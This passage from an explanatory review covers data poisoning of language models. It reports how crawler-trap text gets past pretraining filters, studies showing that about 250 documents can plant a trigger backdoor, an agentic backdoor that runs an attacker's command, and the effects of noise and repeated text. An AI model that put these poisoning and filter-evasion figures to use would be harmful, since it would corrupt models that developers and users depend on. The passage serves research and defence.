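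The low-compute steps that run before DCLM's quality classifier did all the filtering. The classifier itself would have been a poor defence here. When Zhang and colleagues gave it Iocaine's pages directly, it scored 89.7% of them above the cut-off. This type of classifier relies mainly on which words and short phrases a text contains, so it may not detect that the text as a whole is meaningless.

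Nepenthes is harder to catch with simple rules because its random text copies the word patterns of real prose, so it has a normal mix of common words, long words and symbols. FineWeb removed most of it with its own quality rules, C4 with a rule about how lines look, and DCLM with its classifier. Nepenthes still passed DCLM ten times as often as raw pages did, mainly because all of its text is in English.

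Pages that Common Crawl had saved from the Nepenthes maze passed the filters at similar rates: 3.0% for FineWeb, 6.1% for C4 and 5.9% for DCLM. The FineWeb rate is also consistent with the released dataset, in which Zhang and colleagues found one maze page. That page came from a crawl that had saved 34 maze pages, and 3.0% of 34 is about one.

A filter based on perplexity would catch most of this text, because random word sequences are hard to predict. Only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed such a filter after Zhang and colleagues removed the page code, but none of the pipelines they reproduced includes one. In DataComp-LM's comparison, perplexity filtering produced slightly worse models than a quality classifier (29.0 against 30.2). A perplexity filter also wouldn't help against Poison Fountain, whose prose was more predictable than real web text, with a median perplexity of 31 against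 42.

The blogger's home-made trap got a much larger share of its pages through the filters than Nepenthes did, although its text was just as random. FineWeb kept 69.1% of its distinct pages, and C4 kept 63.6%. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the trap and changed one property of its pages at a time, the share that FineWeb kept ranged from 0% to 91.9%. Survival therefore depends heavily on page format, and the features that matter differ between pipelines, so the low rates for Nepenthes and Iocaine may not hold for other traps.

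### Deduplication caught only the trap that reused pages

The same home-made trap reused its pages, one of them under 13 addresses, so removing exact copies cut its 179 captures to 55 documents. The near-duplicate check was the only step in FineWeb's pipeline that removed any of those 55.

Deduplication removed only 16 of the 525 captures (3%) from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which keep generating new text, compared with 69% of those from the home-made trap.

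These tools can easily generate new text, so deduplication is a weak defence against anyone who knows about it. It does stop the simplest approach, which is to post the same page thousands of times.

### How filtering changes the poison rate

Filtering lowers the poison rate only if it removes a larger share of the poison than of the ordinary text. When the poison rate is small:

poison rate after filtering ≈ poison rate before × (pass rate of poison / pass rate of ordinary pages)

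At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, C4's pipeline would cut the share of Nepenthes text to about a quarter of its original level (3.6/15.3) but more than triple the share of Poison Fountain prose (50.8/15.3). FineWeb's would cut the share of book-based Nepenthes text by about a third and raise the share of Poison Fountain prose by half. DCLM's would increase the share of Nepenthes text tenfold, but this figure is very rough because only about four raw pages passed.

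The amounts found so far are still small. Even a tenfold increase would raise the tools' share of the six crawls from about 0.00004% to 0.0004%, or four documents in a million.

Public pipelines are good at removing exact copies, templated spam and pages of links without an article. They also remove most random text, unless its page format suits the filters. They reject some fluent prose with false statements because of its format, but otherwise do little to remove it. They do almost nothing about tidy code with faulty logic.

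Some companies now filter training data by content. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com trained language models to score every web document on several measures, including factual accuracy, and kept only documents with high overall scores. It also trained a small model to score code, using a larger model's ratings. These checks could catch some of what the public pipelines miss, but JD.com reports no test on planted text, and the language models that Zhang and colleagues tried did not reliably spot Poison Fountain's errors.

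## Gibberish on command from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could make a model write gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. People who serve poisoned text to crawlers often cite this experiment as proof that a tiny amount can ruin a model, but the models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

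### How the experiment worked

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. It continued with the trigger, a short tag that normal writing would almost never contain, and ended with several hundred tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce random tokens after the tag.

Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

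To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 pieces of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured the perplexity of what the model wrote, which is high for gibberish, and considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The perplexities below are approximate readings from charts that Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published with the results.

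| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Perplexity increase from the trigger | Perplexity without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 25–50 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 | 10–30 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | under 30 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | under 30 |

The largest model's poison rate was about a twentieth of the smallest's, but its backdoor was at least as strong. Perplexity jumped once a model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had processed.

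The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The poisoned documents in the pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged under 40 words, so it isn't clear that 250 of those would have the same effect. The largest dataset in the experiment was also small by modern standards. Olmo 3's mix of 6 trillion tokens is about 23 times larger, and nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

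### Ordinary text stayed normal

When prompts lacked the trigger, the perplexity of the models' writing stayed low throughout training, whether the data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Perplexity is a coarse test of quality, because a model can write fluently even if it has lost factual knowledge or become worse at reasoning.

Souly and colleagues also ran eight standard benchmarks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the German-switching backdoor. Its scores ranged from 1.0 percentage point below the clean model's to 0.6 points above, and were 0.04 points lower on average. These differences are probably noise.

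Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used far more poison in an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their poisoned documents imitated chats in which a user's message contains a trigger and the assistant replies with random characters. They called this a "denial-of-service" attack. After pretraining, they trained the models further on clean example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, as a developer would when building a chatbot.

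A response counted as gibberish if a separate language model gave it a perplexity above 100. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished chatbots wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant differences on eight benchmarks, although these could have missed a small effect on general abilities. This is better evidence about general harm than the 250-document result because the models saw much more poison. It made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

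Other backdoors can be easier to remove. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the German-switching backdoor from their 6.9-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests didn't measurably survive ordinary safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that 0.1% poison could plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. That backdoor survived later clean training and didn't lower benchmark scores, but it was much weaker at lower poison rates.

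### Why the number matters for a backdoor

A rare trigger has no competition from clean data. Suppose that a model learns its training data perfectly. After any given phrase, it will produce gibberish as often as the training data does:

chance of gibberish = poisoned uses of the phrase / (poisoned uses + clean uses)

If the phrase appears in 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones, the chance that gibberish follows it is 250/250, or 100%. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text doesn't change that if none of it contains the phrase.

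With a more common phrase, the chance of gibberish falls as the dataset grows. Suppose the phrase appears in one clean document per million. A dataset of 100 million documents then contains 100 clean uses alongside the 250 poisoned ones, so the chance of gibberish is 250/350, or 71%. A dataset of 10 billion documents contains 10,000 clean uses, and the chance falls to 2.4%.

Real models don't learn perfectly, so they need to see the trigger a certain number of times, which is presumably why 100 documents weren't enough. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone, the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They suggest that larger models may make up for this kind of dilution because they need fewer examples to learn.

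Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied backdoors in a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of data, a model simple enough to solve exactly. When the poison rate a is small, the backdoor's success rises in proportion to a, but the loss of accuracy on clean data rises only in proportion to a². So at low rates, an attacker can gain a useful backdoor while doing almost no general harm.

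They offer their theory as an explanation for the near-constant number of documents, but it is only a partial one. In their model, an attacker who cuts the poison rate by a factor of 100 has to make the trigger about three times stronger to get the same result. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger at every dataset size.

A backdoor can share parts of the network with normal processing without affecting normal output. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted two harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that respond to a trigger. Depending on model size, three to six of the ten heads most important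 for the trigger were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the trigger's signal travels in a form that normal language processing doesn't interfere with.

### Why the share matters for general harm

An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall can't rely on a rare trigger phrase, because ordinary text has to set off the harm. The 13-billion-parameter run had about 620,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. If the 250 documents had contained no trigger, the model would have learned to give gibberish almost no probability after a normal sentence. General harm should therefore depend on the poisoned share of the training data rather than on a fixed number of documents.

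### Could many triggers add up?

One objection is that an attacker could plant many backdoors. If each takes 250 documents, a thousand would take 250,000, or about 420 million tokens, which would be only 0.007% of Olmo 3's training mix.

A thousand rare triggers would still do little harm to ordinary users, who would almost never type one. To harm them, the attacker would need phrases that people actually use, and those also appear in clean text. If the chosen phrases appear in 1% of ordinary documents, a dataset of a billion documents would have 10 million clean documents containing at least one of them. If the attacker had to match these one for one, they would need 10 million poisoned documents, or about 1% of the dataset. Fewer poisoned documents might be enough, especially if each contained several triggers, but the number needed would still grow with the dataset.

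Some evidence for this comes from image generators. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a way to alter pictures so that a model learns, for example, to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of them. The ratio for text could be quite different.

Many triggers might also damage a model by interfering with each other or with what it has already learned. Experiments on language models have used too few triggers to rule this out. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to misclassify text containing any of three names. All three triggers worked about as well together as separately. The error rate on text without a trigger stayed near 20%, but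 the researchers compared it with the rate for one-trigger models, not clean models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, far fewer than a thousand.

In image models, large numbers of attacks did cause general damage. The *Nightshade* researchers took Stable Diffusion XL, already trained on more than 600 million images, and trained it further on 100,000 clean images plus 100 poisoned images for each concept they attacked. The table shows how well its pictures matched their prompts (higher is better) and their FID, a standard measure of image quality (lower is better). The poison rates are calculated from the numbers of images.

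| Concepts attacked | Poison rate in the new data | Match with prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that outputs random noise | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The damage spread to prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "seashell". This is the best support for the objection, but the poison rates were very high. A model trained from scratch on a million images needed 500 attacked concepts for similar damage, which is still a poison rate of about 5%.

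The attacks also targeted ordinary words, so the poison contradicted what the model had learned from clean images. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) attributes the collapse to such conflicts between pictures and text, and proposes a way to plant many backdoors in an image model without causing it. Rare triggers in text would conflict with very little, so they may be much less likely to cause a collapse, even in large numbers.

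Nobody seems to have planted hundreds of triggers in a language model during pretraining and then measured its held-out loss. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose 0.1% experiment used enough poison for about 240 backdoors of 250 documents each. They found no general harm, but all of that poison shared one trigger, and one association may be much easier to keep separate from everything else a model learns than 240 different ones.

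## Random strings and shuffled words

The gibberish in the backdoor experiments always followed a trigger, so the models could learn to produce it only there. Other researchers have added gibberish without a trigger and measured its effect on predictions on clean text. In most cases it did little damage, even though they used far more of it than anyone is likely to get into a real training set.

### GPT-2 with up to 20% noise

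Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Their clean data was OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 billion tokens from web pages linked from Reddit. They made noise by drawing tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, and made about 100 of those tokens more frequent than the rest to match a pattern they had seen in real gibberish on the web. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data.

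Loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20% noise. Training never collapsed, and the loss kept falling until the runs ended.

Even this small rise came partly from training on less real text. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with 20% noise processed a fifth less real text than the clean one. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had processed equal amounts of real text, the gap was smaller. The clean model processed about 197 billion tokens, or nearly 25 passes over OpenWebText, so losing a few of those passes probably does little harm.

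A larger version of GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, gave a similar result. After 100,000 steps, its loss was 2.82 on clean data and 2.83 with 5% noise.

Models trained with noise had a lower loss than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a site for scientific papers. Ru and colleagues suggest that some noise may make a model more robust. But they trained only one small model for each kind and amount of noise, so the lower loss could also be due to chance.

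### Why separate noise does so little

A string of random tokens almost never matches anything in real text, so Ru and colleagues assume that no context appears in both the noise and the real text. Under that assumption, the noise doesn't change the correct prediction for any real context, and a model with enough capacity could predict real text exactly as well as before.

Real models have limited capacity, so getting better at the noise might make them worse at real text. Ru and colleagues describe this as a trade. Let p_c be the typical probability that a clean model gives to the correct token in real text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that the model can raise p_n by a small amount only by lowering p_c by k times as much. With a share a of noise in the data, the trade reduces the training loss only if:

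a / (k × p_n) > (1 − a) / p_c

A loss of 2.9 on real text makes p_c about 0.055, and p_n is about 0.00002 if the model can only guess among 50,000 tokens. At 5% noise, the trade is worthwhile only if k is below about 145. If k is higher, the same model is best for both noisy and clean data. Ru and colleagues argue that k is large for random noise, because a model can't get much better at predicting random tokens, however much worse it gets on real text. In their experiments, the loss on the noise fell very slowly.

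The theory describes the best possible model for the data, so it leaves out the training steps that the noise uses up. It still explains well why the noise did so little lasting damage. Ru and colleagues also apply it to multilingual models. French is a kind of noise to a model of English, but its contexts differ enough that the same model can learn both.

### One drop in accuracy, from a different kind of noise

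The theory also predicts that noise does less harm if it is easier to predict. Ru and colleagues tested this with a fifth model, for which they drew the noise tokens' ID numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 25,128 with a standard deviation of 500. About 95% of the noise came from 2,000 neighbouring ID numbers. At a rate of 5%, this Gaussian noise raised the loss on clean text by less than uniform noise did.

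They then tested all five models on four tasks: rating film reviews as good or bad, rating them on a five-point scale, sorting posts into 20 newsgroups, and judging customer reviews. They left each model unchanged and trained two kinds of small classifier on its internal output, one linear and the other a two-layer network.

| Noise in training data | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, two-layer classifier |
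|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% uniform | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% uniform | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% uniform | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Uniform noise made no clear difference, even at 20%. The largest drop, 1.4 percentage points, came from Gaussian noise, although the model trained with it had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% uniform noise. Ru and colleagues conclude that a model's loss doesn't fully determine how well it does on other tasks.

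The warning is reasonable, but this drop is weak evidence for it. More than half of the drop came from the five-point film ratings, where accuracy fell from 49.19% to 46.15%. The drop disappeared with the two-layer classifier, so the model had apparently kept the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use as well.

### Noise scattered inside real documents

Ru and colleagues put all their noise at the end of the dataset, so nearly every passage a model trained on was either all noise or all real text. The results can be much worse when noise and real text share a document.

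In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens throughout real documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters to measure how often training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and didn't come back down. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 steps. Because identical runs can differ by chance, they repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

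The kind of noise mattered a lot. Training diverged more often when the noise was drawn from a few tokens than when it was drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, as most of Ru and colleagues' noise was. Whether those few tokens were common or rare made almost no difference. Inserting noise between real tokens was also worse than overwriting them.

When the noise was made from only five tokens, a model with 540 million parameters never diverged at a noise rate of 30% and always diverged at 70%. Larger models diverged more often, especially those with more layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at a noise rate of 5%.

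The problem here was unstable training rather than a lack of capacity, so this result is compatible with the idea that larger models tolerate noise better. A transformer, the standard design for language models, calculates scores that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. Noise made some of these scores grow very large. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with QK-layernorm, a known method that rescales the vectors used to calculate the scores. With it, no run of the 540-million-parameter model diverged, even at 70% noise.

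The noise did harm even when training didn't diverge. In runs that stayed stable without the fix, loss on clean tokens got worse as the noise rate rose, and clean data always gave the best result.

An attacker would have to put the noise into other people's documents, and even one comment on every page that allows comments would make up only about 0.12% of tokens. A developer could also stop the run, apply the fix and restart from an earlier point. That would waste some computing time but wouldn't necessarily make the finished model worse.

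### Eight times as much junk as ordinary text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested datasets with far more than 20% junk. To find the best model each dataset could produce with unlimited computing power, they trained models of several sizes for many different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss. They measured loss on English web pages, educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style writing.

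Their basic dataset was a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with no filtering beyond text extraction. They added two kinds of junk to it:

- Random strings. They invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters, such as "wdws" or "hqovl", and strung them together in random order.
- Shuffled documents. They took other pages from Common Crawl and put the words of each page in random order.

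They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as there was in the original sample, which makes a poison rate of 89%.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with either kind of junk at every amount tested. The gap closed with larger models. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled dataset except the largest gave a better result than the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The model trained on the largest, which had eight times as much junk, hadn't caught up when the researchers stopped at 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling and they expect it would have caught up with more training.

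Random strings harmed the small model less than shuffled text did, presumably because they are easier to tell apart from real writing. They also helped the larger models less, though adding 20% random strings still improved the results slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have made the model less likely to memorise its small dataset, or may have helped because they look a little like words separated by spaces.

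Shuffled text can help because it still contains information. Shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can still learn that they are related. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, whereas a model trained on the original sample alone had gone through it about 16 times by 11 billion tokens.

The experiment shows that shuffled pages can be more useful than another pass over the same text, but not that they are more useful than new, ordinary pages. A developer would normally have such pages and would choose them over shuffled ones.

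These results suggest that crawler traps such as Nepenthes are a poor way to damage a large model, but Mohri and colleagues didn't test the kind of text Nepenthes produces. Its Markov-chain pages keep more of the structure of real writing than shuffled pages do, but the words on a page don't stay on one subject.

### The exception at the start of a document

A model can recognise a shuffled document only after processing some of it, so Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on the first tokens of each document separately. They compared two 330-million-parameter models, one trained on the original sample and the other on that sample plus twice as much shuffled text. The second model had a lower loss averaged over whole documents, but it had no advantage on the first token.

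This is because two thirds of the documents in its training data began with a word from a random place in the text, and a model has no earlier words from which to predict the first one. More capacity can't fix this, so Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to do any better.

The effect on the model as a whole is tiny. If a model learns the mixture perfectly, the extra loss on the first token is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, which averages to about 0.001 per token over a thousand-token document. People also rarely need a model to predict the first word of a document without context.

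### Why larger models can keep good and bad data apart

Mohri and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why capacity matters. A single matrix stands in for the language model and turns an input x into a prediction of an output y. The matrix has a limited rank r, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it can represent.

The data comes from k tasks, some useful and some junk. Each task has one pattern to learn, and the inputs of different tasks are orthogonal, meaning that they have no directions in common. The model can therefore always tell which task an input belongs to. Mohri and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error is:

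lowest error = σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise

Each σ² measures how much one pattern matters to the total error, and the patterns are ordered from largest σ² to smallest. The matrix keeps the first r patterns and loses the rest. If r is at least the number of tasks, it loses nothing, and the junk doesn't affect the useful predictions.

Suppose the data contains three equally strong, unrelated patterns. A common useful pattern makes up 60% of the data, a rare useful one makes up 15%, and junk makes up 25%. A matrix of rank 2 keeps the common pattern and the junk, because they affect the total error most, and loses the rare useful pattern. A matrix of rank 3 keeps all three. In this model, junk pushes out the least common useful knowledge first.

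Mohri and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and a language model is far more complicated than one matrix. The explanation also assumes perfectly separable inputs and unlimited data. Within those limits, it matches their results, in which junk hurt the smallest model and did little or no lasting harm to larger ones.

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when useful text and junk are hard to tell apart. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on made-up biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. In one test, only an eighth of the training tokens came from biographies the models were supposed to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The two kinds of biography differed only in the details of each person's life.

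Each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, with or without junk, so the junk didn't displace any useful text. The models still stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge when junk was present. Longer training narrowed the gap, but even after 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, models trained with junk stored about 1.3 times less than models trained without it for 100 exposures.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, the loss of knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as those trained for 100 exposures without junk. The token contained no information about any person's life, so it probably worked by helping the model separate useful text from junk.

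A real website's name could work as such a marker, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding it to the start of each page. This would be an easy defence against a site full of generated text, but it would do much less against a hostile comment on a good site.

### Raw Common Crawl against five filters

If large models can cope with so much junk, filtering might eventually be unnecessary. Mohri and colleagues tested this by applying five filters to their 670-million-token sample and training models on what was left.

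| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
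| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

For the smallest model, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to overtake any of the first four filtered datasets. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered datasets, and did so sooner for larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37.

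This result is surprising because more than 70% of the unfiltered text failed the English filter and all three test sets are in English. But it fits Ru and colleagues' explanation of multilingual models, since text in another language is easy to tell apart from English.

The comparison puts the strictest filter at a disadvantage, because DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, and a long training run would repeat the same few pages thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens that had passed this filter, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results. But a developer who filters the full Common Crawl with DCLM-Baseline gets about 3.8 trillion tokens, which is enough for a long run with little repetition.

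### How much computing power it would take

The advantage of unfiltered data takes longer to appear as the dataset grows. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered data overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered data overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but would never have done so on the largest.

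Mohri and colleagues used this pattern to estimate when unfiltered data would win for their full copy of Common Crawl, which has 240 trillion tokens. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

They made the projection in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the data. Both give about 10³⁰ operations. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

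At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would be enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for roughly 40 passes over all 240 trillion tokens. No developer is close to using this much compute, so filtering will remain worthwhile for some time.

The projection is also uncertain. The largest sample in the experiments had 10 billion tokens, and the full archive is 24,000 times larger. Some of the crossing points behind the projection are estimates, because the researchers stopped those runs before the unfiltered data had caught up. The experiments compared unfiltered data only with RefinedWeb, and a different filter might keep its advantage for longer.

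The experiments also differ from commercial training in other ways. A small random sample contains fewer duplicate pages than the whole archive, and the sample used here predates most AI-generated web text. The researchers didn't vary the mix of data during training or add a post-training stage. They also used only dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Zhang and colleagues found that noise made training diverge about equally often in both designs, but they didn't test whether mixtures of experts can also benefit from junk.

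Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful than odd-looking text, because false statements give wrong answers in contexts that also occur in good text.

### Junk still takes the place of useful text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, describe filtering as a way to get better models with less computing power. They also warn that heavily filtered datasets will become too small as computing budgets grow, so the best amount of filtering depends on the budget.

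Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured the cost of junk when a model makes just one pass over a dataset of fixed size. They used web pages from C4 and corrupted between 0% and 50% of them by replacing half the tokens on each with random ones. They trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with three runs for each combination. The results fitted this formula, where D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of documents left intact:

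loss = 3.44 + 1,442 / (D^0.396 × Q^0.401)

The table gives the increase in loss according to the formula. Only half the tokens in a corrupted document are random, so when 10% of documents are corrupted, 5% of all tokens are random.

| Training tokens | Loss with no corruption | Increase with 10% of documents corrupted | Increase with 50% of documents corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.42 | 0.042 (1.0%) | 0.31 (7.1%) |
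| 1 billion | 3.83 | 0.017 (0.4%) | 0.13 (3.3%) |
| 10 billion | 3.60 | 0.007 (0.2%) | 0.05 (1.4%) |

The damage shrinks as the dataset grows because a small model benefits less and less from extra text, so poisoning some of that text does less harm.

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that corruption reduces the useful amount of data less than proportionally, since the exponent on Q is well below 1. But the formula raises D to almost the same power, so corrupting 10% of the documents has nearly the same effect as removing 10% of the data. The corrupted documents therefore contributed almost nothing useful, even though half of their tokens were still correct, but they did little harm beyond replacing clean documents.

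If the same holds at a larger scale, an attacker would need a great deal of gibberish to do little harm. Making up 5% of a training mix of 6 trillion tokens would take 300 billion tokens, or 300 million pages of a thousand tokens each, all of which would have to get through curation. A developer who didn't notice the gibberish would lose about 5% of the run's useful text, and could make up for it by training about 5% longer.

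## The same text repeated many times

Gibberish does little harm partly because a model can't get much better at predicting it. If a passage is repeated enough times, however, a model can memorise it and predict it almost perfectly, and memorising it may use up capacity that the model needs for other text.

In the classic experiment, described in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. Each model saw 90% of the tokens only once. The other 10% came from a small random sample of the same dataset, repeated many times. In the worst case, a model with 800 million parameters predicted unseen text only about as well as a model with 340 to 400 million parameters trained without the repeated text.

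The usual summary is that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times halved the model's effective size. That is accurate, but the 0.1% counts each repeated passage only once:

0.1% of 100 billion tokens × 100 repeats = 10 billion tokens = 10% of training

This is a poison rate of 10%, but the harm is much greater than losing a tenth of the useful text would explain. By the researchers' rough numbers, halving the model's size raises its loss from about 2.0 to 2.2, or 10%. By comparison, when Subramanyam and colleagues corrupted 10% of documents with random tokens, the loss rose by 1% or less.

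### Why a middle number of repeats does the most harm

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some simple arithmetic. If the 800-million-parameter model treats the repeated text like any other text, its average training loss is 2.0. If it memorises the repeated text, the loss on that text falls to zero. Suppose that this takes up so much capacity that the loss on everything else rises to 2.2. The average is then:

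0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

Since 1.98 is less than 2.0, training favours memorisation, even though the model gets worse at 90% of its data.

The harm depends on how many times the text repeats. If the repeated 10% is a large amount of text seen twice, the model can't memorise it, and the repetition does little harm. If it is a tiny amount of text seen thousands of times, the model memorises it using very little capacity. The harm is greatest in between, when the text is short enough to memorise but long enough that memorising it uses much of the model's capacity. In the experiments, the harm peaked at about the number of repeats where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

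The same arithmetic suggests a limit on the harm at lower rates. If repeated text makes up a share f of training, memorising it lowers the average loss only while the loss on other text stays below 2.0/(1 − f). That loss can rise by 11% when f is 10%, but by only 1% when f is 1%, and 0.1% when f is 0.1%. This is a rough guide, because training doesn't always reach the lowest average loss.

### Damage to copying

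Repeated text in the training data hurt models' ability to copy more than their ability to predict ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, pasted 11 times in a row. A good model predicts the later copies easily. When 3% of the training data was repeated text, at the most damaging number of repeats, models copied as badly as models a third of their size trained without repeated text. Their loss on ordinary text was only as bad as that of a model about 15% smaller.

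Copying matters because a model often has to reuse names and phrases from earlier in a text. One test compared two versions of a very small model on a paragraph that repeats the name "Potters", which the model splits into "Pot" and "ters". The last three times the name appeared, the clean version gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while the version trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%.

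The researchers traced part of the problem to the loss of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads work for any text, including text the model has never seen, so losing them hurts the model more than memorising a few passages helps it. Fine-tuning the models on new text repaired much of the overall damage, but not all of it.

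They measured loss rather than performance on practical tasks, and didn't try weight decay, a standard training setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero.

### A repeat of the experiment in 2026

The 2022 models all trained on the same amount of text, so the small ones saw far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by scaling the amount of text with model size. They again made repeated text 10% of the training data and used models with 34 to 344 million parameters.

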